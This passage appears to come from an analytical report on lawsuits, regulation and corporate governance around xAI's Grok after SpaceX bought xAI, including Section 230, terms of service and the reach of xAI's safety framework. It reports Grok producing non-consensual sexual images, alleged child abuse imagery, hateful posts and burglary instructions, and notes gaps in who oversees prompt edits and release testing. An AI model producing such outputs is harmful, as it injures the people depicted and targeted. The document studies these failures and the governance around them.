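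Oregon and Virginia filed the first state lawsuits over the images on 23 November, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each state named SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence, one a corporation and the other an LLC. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both SpaceX Super Intelligence companies previously used the xAI name. Because the states named all four companies, they do not have to work out in advance which one controlled which part of Grok.

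Both cases rely on consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and concealed risks. Oregon makes similar claims and also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself "unconscionable", which challenges the product more directly. The maximum penalty for a wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic as a separate violation. Injunctions could matter more than the fines, since a judge could order changes to how Grok handles photographs.

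Some of Oregon's evidence comes from reports to the CyberTipline, an American clearing house for suspected child exploitation. According to the complaint, as reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the two companies together sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. A surge in abuse could explain the increase, but so could better detection, and the combined figure does not separate Grok's images from material that users uploaded. It is harder to explain why fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI submitted from 2025 onwards initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

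Baltimore had sued X Corp., X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and SpaceX eight months earlier under its consumer protection ordinance. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) seeks civil penalties and an injunction.

### Minnesota's ban

A Minnesota law, in force from 1 August 2026, forbids website operators and software developers from letting users generate a realistic intimate body part that does not appear in the original photograph of an identifiable person. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each access, download or use, so 2,000 images could cost a company $1 billion. Liability is strict, so a company may have to pay even if it took care to prevent the image.

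X.AI LLC sued the state's attorney general in late July to block the law. X Corp. was not a plaintiff. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists only a First Amendment free-speech claim. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order, citing xAI's delay of nearly three months after the law was signed. He also refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes him accepting the state's view that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough".

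On 2 October, the federal appeals court for the region put Minnesota's ban on AI nudification on hold during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is hard to tell from the order who will win.

xAI's objection has some force. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the law is not limited to images made without consent and could cover people who edit pictures of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which had supported an earlier version, turned against the final one. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. A law that punished companies for knowingly or carelessly allowing such images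 would be easier to defend and would still have covered much of what happened on X in January.

### The private suits

Private plaintiffs have mostly sued xAI. A group of women filed a proposed class action against X.AI Corp. in federal court in California on 23 January, alleging that the company knew the danger and failed to build safeguards (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). In July a judge allowed them to remain anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

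The law firm Lieff Cabraser followed on 16 March with a class action on behalf of children. It alleges that xAI knowingly designed a tool for making abuse images and profited from it, partly by licensing it to other companies' apps. If that is true, restrictions on X would not have solved the problem. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that a third proposed class action, from late August, alleges that xAI fed abusive outputs back into Grok's training. In that case, X could not fix the harm by deleting posts, because the model's weights would be part of it. No court has tested this allegation.

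| Case or action | Whom it names | Legal theory | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | xAI | State laws on sexual images and business conduct | Investigation and cease-and-desist letter |
| Oregon | SpaceX, X Corp., both SpaceX Super Intelligence companies | Misleading and unconscionable trade practices | Filed November 2026 |
| Virginia | The same four companies | Misleading consumers | Filed November 2026 |
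| Baltimore | X Corp., X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC, SpaceX | City consumer protection ordinance | No known ruling |
| Women's class action | X.AI Corp. | Failure to build safeguards | Judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, September 2026 |
| Children's class action | xAI | Knowingly designing and profiting from the tool | No known ruling |
| Training class action | xAI | Reusing abusive images in training | Filed August 2026 |
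| xAI's suit against Minnesota | The state's attorney general | First Amendment | State law on hold since October 2026 |

These rulings concern where a case should be heard, who may stay anonymous and whether a law applies while a case is pending. None of them decides whether xAI or X is liable for an image.

### Is Grok's reply somebody else's content?

The companies' strongest defence could be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user defames somebody on X, the victim can generally sue the user but not X. Its exceptions include federal criminal law, so Section 230 would not stop a federal prosecution over child abuse images.

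The argument about Grok depends on who "provided" the reply. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A service can therefore lose its protection for an item it helped to create.

xAI could argue that the user creates the image. The user picks the photograph and types the instruction, and Grok carries it out, much as photo-editing software would. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, the federal appeals court that covers California held that neutral tools do not make a site responsible for what people do with them. xAI could add that language models rework text that other people wrote, as search engines do when they show extracts. There is a practical argument too: without protection, AI companies might refuse many harmless requests to avoid being sued over a few bad ones.

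The opposing argument also draws on Roommates.com, in which the court denied protection where the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. When someone uploads a picture of a clothed woman and Grok undresses her, Grok draws the undressed body, and that part of the picture is the reason she can sue. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have taken the same view. These opinions do not bind a court, but they closely follow the law's words "in whole or in part".

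The case against protection seems stronger overall, though its strength varies across the three incidents. It is strongest for May 2025, when a user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and Grok wrote about South Africa because of an instruction in its prompt. The user contributed nothing to the South Africa content. In July, the hatred often came from users, but xAI's software included an instruction for Grok to reflect their tone. xAI's argument for protection is strongest for the image edits, because the user asked for exactly what Grok produced.

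Even without Section 230, most of the July posts would probably have been lawful in the United States, because the First Amendment protects much hate speech. The instructions for breaking into a named man's house are a more likely basis for a lawsuit.

X Corp. has a better Section 230 defence than xAI. It can argue that the @grok account belongs to a separate company, which makes xAI the other "content provider" and X only the host. American plaintiffs could answer that X supplied the edit button and helped to develop the images. X's defence is weakest for the private Grok chat, which X Corp. provides itself. In Britain, treating @grok as a separate company's account could hurt X, because the bot would then be an ordinary user whose posts X must moderate.

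Plaintiffs can also try to avoid the question. A claim that a company designed a dangerous product may concern its own conduct rather than its role as a publisher, which is probably why the class actions emphasize safeguards. The states' claims about misleading assurances concern the companies' own words. But in September, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, as Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports. Other companies made the apps in that case, whereas xAI made Grok, so the states should have an easier time.

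xAI also has to be careful about what it argues in Minnesota. If it defends Grok's images as its own speech, plaintiffs elsewhere will say that Section 230 cannot protect them as somebody else's. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning against TikTok in 2024, when it treated the platform's recommendations as TikTok's own expression. xAI could avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to speak. No court seems to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers anything Grok has written or drawn.

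### What the terms of service can do

The companies publicly answered the states by blaming users. In a statement that X's Safety account posted and a SpaceXSI spokesperson sent to Newsweek, the company said people had obtained the images by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working to get around its safeguards. That surely describes some users, but it is a poor description of January as a whole, when many people simply asked the bot to put an adult stranger in a bikini, which xAI's own policy seems not to have prohibited.

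xAI's terms for the app and X's terms for Grok on X both put responsibility on the user in much the same way. xAI's consumer terms treat the prompt and the reply together as the user's content and make the user responsible for it. X has also counted prompts and outputs as user content since January 2026.

This can help the companies against the person who typed the request, for example when they suspend an account, but it does little against the woman in the photograph. She did not request the image, whether or not she uses X. If she has no account, she never agreed to X's terms. If she has one, the terms may affect where she can sue. Holding a user responsible for the South African replies would be even odder, because nobody in those threads had requested them.

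The terms may not bind everyone who uses Grok. In a separate privacy case in August, a federal judge in California ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. xAI therefore could not use the terms to move the case to Texas. The same reasoning could weaken a clause that makes users responsible for outputs, although the ruling concerned xAI's screens, not X's.

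The states are using the companies' published rules against them. Oregon cites X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation and xAI's ban on such material as promises that misled consumers. The companies treat these rules as evidence that the users misbehaved. The courts in Oregon and Virginia will have to decide whether the companies, by publishing the rules, also told the public that Grok had protections it lacked.

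## SpaceX's purchase of xAI and which companies the framework binds

When Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's images in November 2026, they named SpaceX as well as the companies that make Grok and run X. SpaceX did not own either company when the images were spreading in early January. It bought their parent, X.AI Holdings, on 2 February, and has since described Grok's risks to investors in some detail. But xAI's safety framework, which xAI rewrote after the purchase, binds only one company in the group.

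### The purchase and the listing

The purchase valued xAI, which by then included X, at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). That was more than twice the $113 billion at which Musk had valued the two businesses ten months earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. As in 2025, Musk controlled both sides of the deal, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

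Little changed for Grok when SpaceX bought xAI. The operating companies stayed separate, Musk still controlled them all, and the December 2025 framework remained in force for almost five more months. The larger change came on 12 June, when SpaceX listed its shares and raised $75 billion. As the owner of xAI and X, it now had to report to outside shareholders.

Those shareholders have little power over Musk. Each Class A share, the kind SpaceX sold to the public, carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. Class B shares therefore carry more than half of the votes if they make up more than 1/11, or about 9%, of all shares. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. SpaceX left Musk's exact percentages blank in its draft prospectus of 1 June, but wrote that he would hold more than half of the votes in director elections.

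This makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some governance requirements. SpaceX did not expect its compensation and nominating committee to consist entirely of independent directors. The exemptions could affect AI safety indirectly, because directors who owe their seats to Musk may be less willing to question him about a product he personally promotes.

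### What the prospectus told investors about Grok

In its risk factor on Grok's outputs, SpaceX warned that its AI might produce inaccurate, harmful or illegal material, and that it might not find every problem in advance despite devoting "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining the technology. It listed prompts, along with models, algorithms and datasets, among the things that may be flawed. But it mostly described misuse as the work of outsiders, whose practices it might not be able to see or control. That description fits the users who asked Grok to undress strangers, but not the unauthorised prompt edit of May 2025 or the retired instructions that xAI's own software restored that July.

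SpaceX was more direct about two features it offers on purpose, "Spicy" mode and "Unhinged" mode, the second of which gives Grok's voice a combative personality. In its filing, SpaceX warned that such features could lead to "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", according to Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. It also called the modes "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", as quoted in *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). Some adults want a rude chatbot, and offering one is a legitimate choice. But after this warning, SpaceX would find it harder to call any resulting harm unforeseen.

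The company also set aside money for lawsuits. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* puts the reserve at roughly $530 million and links it "in part" to complaints about Grok's images. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, overstates the connection by attributing the whole reserve to Grok.

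By 4 August the reserve was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). SpaceX's legal disputes at that point included cases over privacy, patents and Grok's deepfakes, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026). The fall of about $176 million could mean that SpaceX had paid some claims or lowered its estimates. Neither total is specific to Grok. The reserve covers only losses that are "probable and reasonably estimable", so it leaves out any case whose cost SpaceX cannot yet estimate.

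In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, over alleged violations of Brazilian law by X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and their only connection was Musk. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes the case and warns investors that it could face similar actions. A court that wanted to freeze SpaceX's assets over Grok would now have an easier argument, because SpaceX owns both X and Grok's developer, xAI.

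SpaceX also told investors that it relies on Section 230 and the DSA for protection for activities such as "linking, caching, ranking, recommending and hosting", which a platform does with other people's material. SpaceX did not mention generating new material, as Grok does, but it did not present the list as complete.

In a risk factor about managing xAI, SpaceX said it was still putting in place a management team, an organisational structure, and "controls and procedures appropriate for a larger organization like ours". It added, "Many of these steps are not yet complete." It is unclear whether those controls include safety testing or a review of prompt changes. Neither this risk factor nor the one on Grok's outputs mentions xAI's framework, names an executive in charge of Grok's safety or assigns the subject to the board. Risk factors rarely contain such details, so their absence is weak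 evidence about how SpaceX supervises xAI. SpaceX also called itself "highly dependent" on Musk, while noting that he runs Tesla as well and does not give SpaceX his full time.

### Departures and reorganisations

The management team was incomplete partly because xAI's founders were leaving, two of them in the week after the purchase. On 11 February, Musk divided xAI into four areas: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Safety was not one of the four areas, though safety staff may have worked within each of them.

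A month later Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Guodong Zhang, the cofounder who oversaw image generation, announced his departure the same day, and Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him, also left (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026)). It is unclear whether the January images were related to either departure. But Zhang left while several regulators were asking how xAI's image product worked, and three senior people responsible for safety and Grok's behaviour had announced in December that they were leaving.

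On 6 May, Musk announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" (Bernama, *Musk Says xAI to No Longer Operate as Separate Company*, 2026). He seems to have meant the brand and the organisation, not the legal entity, since X.AI LLC sued Minnesota under its own name in late July, after SpaceX had retired the xAI brand. SpaceXSI's earlier 2026 terms described X.AI LLC as a Nevada company, which fits the inference that SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC is the same company renamed. A name change would not affect xAI's legal duties. If SpaceX had absorbed the company, SpaceX itself would probably have become the developer with duties under SB 53.

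The group has grown since the listing. Peers reported in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that SpaceXAI introduced Grok 4.5 in July jointly with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that was about to become a SpaceX subsidiary. By October, Grok's terms listed Cursor among the company's affiliates. A third business can therefore now take part in releasing a Grok model.

### Investors' complaints

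In May, before SpaceX published its prospectus, former OpenAI staff and several nonprofits tried to warn investors in an open letter about "unpriced risks" at xAI. One of the groups was Guidelight AI Standards, which Steven Adler and Page Hedley, both formerly of OpenAI, had founded to improve the safety practices of leading AI companies. In a WIRED article on Encode AI's website, Hedley said that xAI's safety incidents were "far out of proportion to its market share". That is plausible, but Grok's mistakes are also easier to count because, unlike most chatbots, it makes many of them in public.

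The letter also cited the Washington Post's figure of two or three safety staff, which leaves out the people who worked on product safety. According to Encode AI's copy, Adler's main point was that controlling these risks takes serious investment and that xAI had historically invested too little. This matters to investors partly because SpaceX will have to pay if regulators or courts force xAI to build the safeguards that its rivals already have.

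Other complaints concerned governance and accounting. Three days before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors wrote to Musk and the board about SpaceX's governance on behalf of funds that invest workers' retirement savings (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). On 16 June, four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group told the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that SpaceX had left out key facts about xAI. SOC advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX stock.

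SOC criticised the 3 June version of SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) for not disclosing that most of xAI's cofounders left between February and late March, or that Musk had promised to rebuild the company. SOC thought these events should have made SpaceX consider an impairment test, which checks whether an asset has lost so much value that the company must record a loss.

The complaint about disclosure is stronger than the one about accounting. In its draft of 1 June, SpaceX warned that its AI business might experience "leadership turnover, employee attrition" and other disruption, but that warning did not disclose that most of the founders had already left. On the accounting, SpaceX treated the purchase as a deal between companies under common control, and American accounting rules generally require the buyer to keep the old book values in such deals. SpaceX may therefore never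 have recorded the $250 billion price in its accounts as a value to write down.

SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law's request for comment, and the SEC declined to discuss a specific company. The closest thing to an answer is in SpaceX's draft, which predates SOC's letter and in which management described the restructuring as "consistent with the maturation process of rapidly scaling AI platforms". Investors cannot learn from that description who took over the founders' responsibilities for Grok, though it may be accurate and new managers may run xAI better than the founders did.

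### The one company that the framework binds

In the December 2025 framework, xAI called itself "xAI" without specifying a legal entity. SpaceX's prospectus uses the same name for the holding company that acquired X in 2025, so a determined reader could have argued that the December promises covered X too. The June 2026 version, which took effect 18 days after SpaceX's listing, defines xAI as "xAI LLC". This almost certainly means X.AI LLC, the company that offered Grok. The more precise wording makes it much harder to argue that the framework also covers X.

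| Company or person | Influence over Grok on X | Bound by the June 2026 framework? |
|---|---|---|
| X.AI LLC, probably now SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Trains the model, writes the prompt, operates @grok | Yes, as "xAI LLC" |
| X Corp. | Runs the platform and provides the private Grok chat | No |
| X Internet Unlimited Company | Provides X in Europe | No |
| X.AI Holdings | Owns the companies above | No |
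| SpaceX | Owns X.AI Holdings | No |
| Cursor | Jointly introduced Grok 4.5 | No |
| Elon Musk | Controls all of these companies | No |

The framework mentions X only as a place where xAI watches public comments for signs of trouble. Its two-sentence governance section refers to internal structures and "ongoing legal and compliance reviews".

Binding only the developer works well when the developer controls the whole product, but less well for Grok on X, where a sister company controls part of the product and has made no commitments. The approach is still reasonable, because the company that trains a model knows most about its dangers and California's law puts the duty there. A rocket company would not be expected to sign a policy on virology tests. A parent also usually acts through its subsidiary, which must keep its own promises whatever the parent wants.

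Grok's consumer terms protect the whole corporate group, although the framework makes commitments for only one company in it. Under SpaceXSI's October 2026 terms, users waive their right, where the law allows, to bring class actions against any "X, Cursor, or SpaceX entity". American users also agree to cover legal costs that SpaceXSI's parents and affiliates incur because of their use of Grok.

### Three decisions about Grok

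If an xAI engineer rewrites the reply bot's prompt, the framework applies, because it binds xAI and xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards. xAI has promised to keep severe risks acceptable, but it has not promised to test a new prompt before using it. It also reserves the right to change its safeguards "in order to make additional improvements". xAI would have good reason to test the model again if an edit deleted the instruction to refuse weapons requests, since that would undermine its grounds for accepting the model's risk. The framework probably gives xAI no such reason to retest after an edit that tells the bot to match the tone of hateful posts, because it addresses much larger harms.

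Under common control, an edit to Grok's system prompt can come from senior leadership, as when Musk worked on the prompt himself in July 2025. The framework has no rule about who may order such an edit or whether the parent company's chief executive needs a second person's approval. It is most sensibly read as making xAI responsible for its prompt, whoever wrote it, but an employee who would stop a colleague's edit may not stop one by Musk.

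The framework's commitments are weaker if staff at X launch a feature that calls Grok, such as a new button under photographs. X Corp. has no duties under the framework. xAI has to monitor its models after release and assess them fully at least once a year. If X launched the button the day after an annual assessment, nearly a year could pass before xAI had to do another. xAI may run a smaller evaluation sooner but does not have to. In the framework, xAI invites "downstream providers", companies that build on a model, to send it feedback, but does not ask them to give notice before they launch something.

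xAI could still protect itself. It reserves the right to offer different functions to different kinds of users, so it could refuse to let X use image editing on strangers' photographs. With an unrelated customer, a contract would normally settle who gives notice, who tests the feature and who can switch it off. xAI and X may have such a contract, but no public document describes one.

Having one owner could help here, since Musk could make X wait for xAI's tests. But it could also remove the resistance that an independent supplier might offer, because xAI's safety staff would struggle to refuse a feature he wanted. Much therefore depends on what Musk wants, and it is discouraging that he was reportedly unhappy about restrictions on Grok Imagine weeks before the edit button appeared.

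The framework is strictest about new releases. If SpaceX's management ordered xAI to release a Grok model before testing had finished, xAI would have to refuse, because the framework makes its evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use", with no exception for orders from a parent company. Obeying could also violate SB 53, but the maximum penalty for one violation is small for SpaceX, whose share sale raised 75,000 times that amount.

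It is unclear who at xAI could refuse an order from SpaceX. The framework does not specify who decides that a risk is acceptable, whether that person can overrule SpaceX, or whether anyone must tell SpaceX's board about a disagreement. Outsiders could not easily detect an override, because xAI no longer publishes the thresholds a model must meet. SpaceX could also have xAI rewrite the framework first, which SB 53 allows. Management might also order a change that doesn't involve a new model, such as making "Unhinged" mode available to everyone on X. xAI's promise to keep risks acceptable covers "the use of the model", so it could apply to that change, but the requirement to test beforehand is written for releases.

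The listing did give SpaceX one new reason to keep testing its AI. SpaceX has told investors that it devotes significant resources to this testing. If management then ordered xAI to skip the tests and the share price fell when this became known, shareholders could sue over their losses, using that statement to argue that SpaceX had misled them. They could do this even if Grok had never harmed them in any other way.
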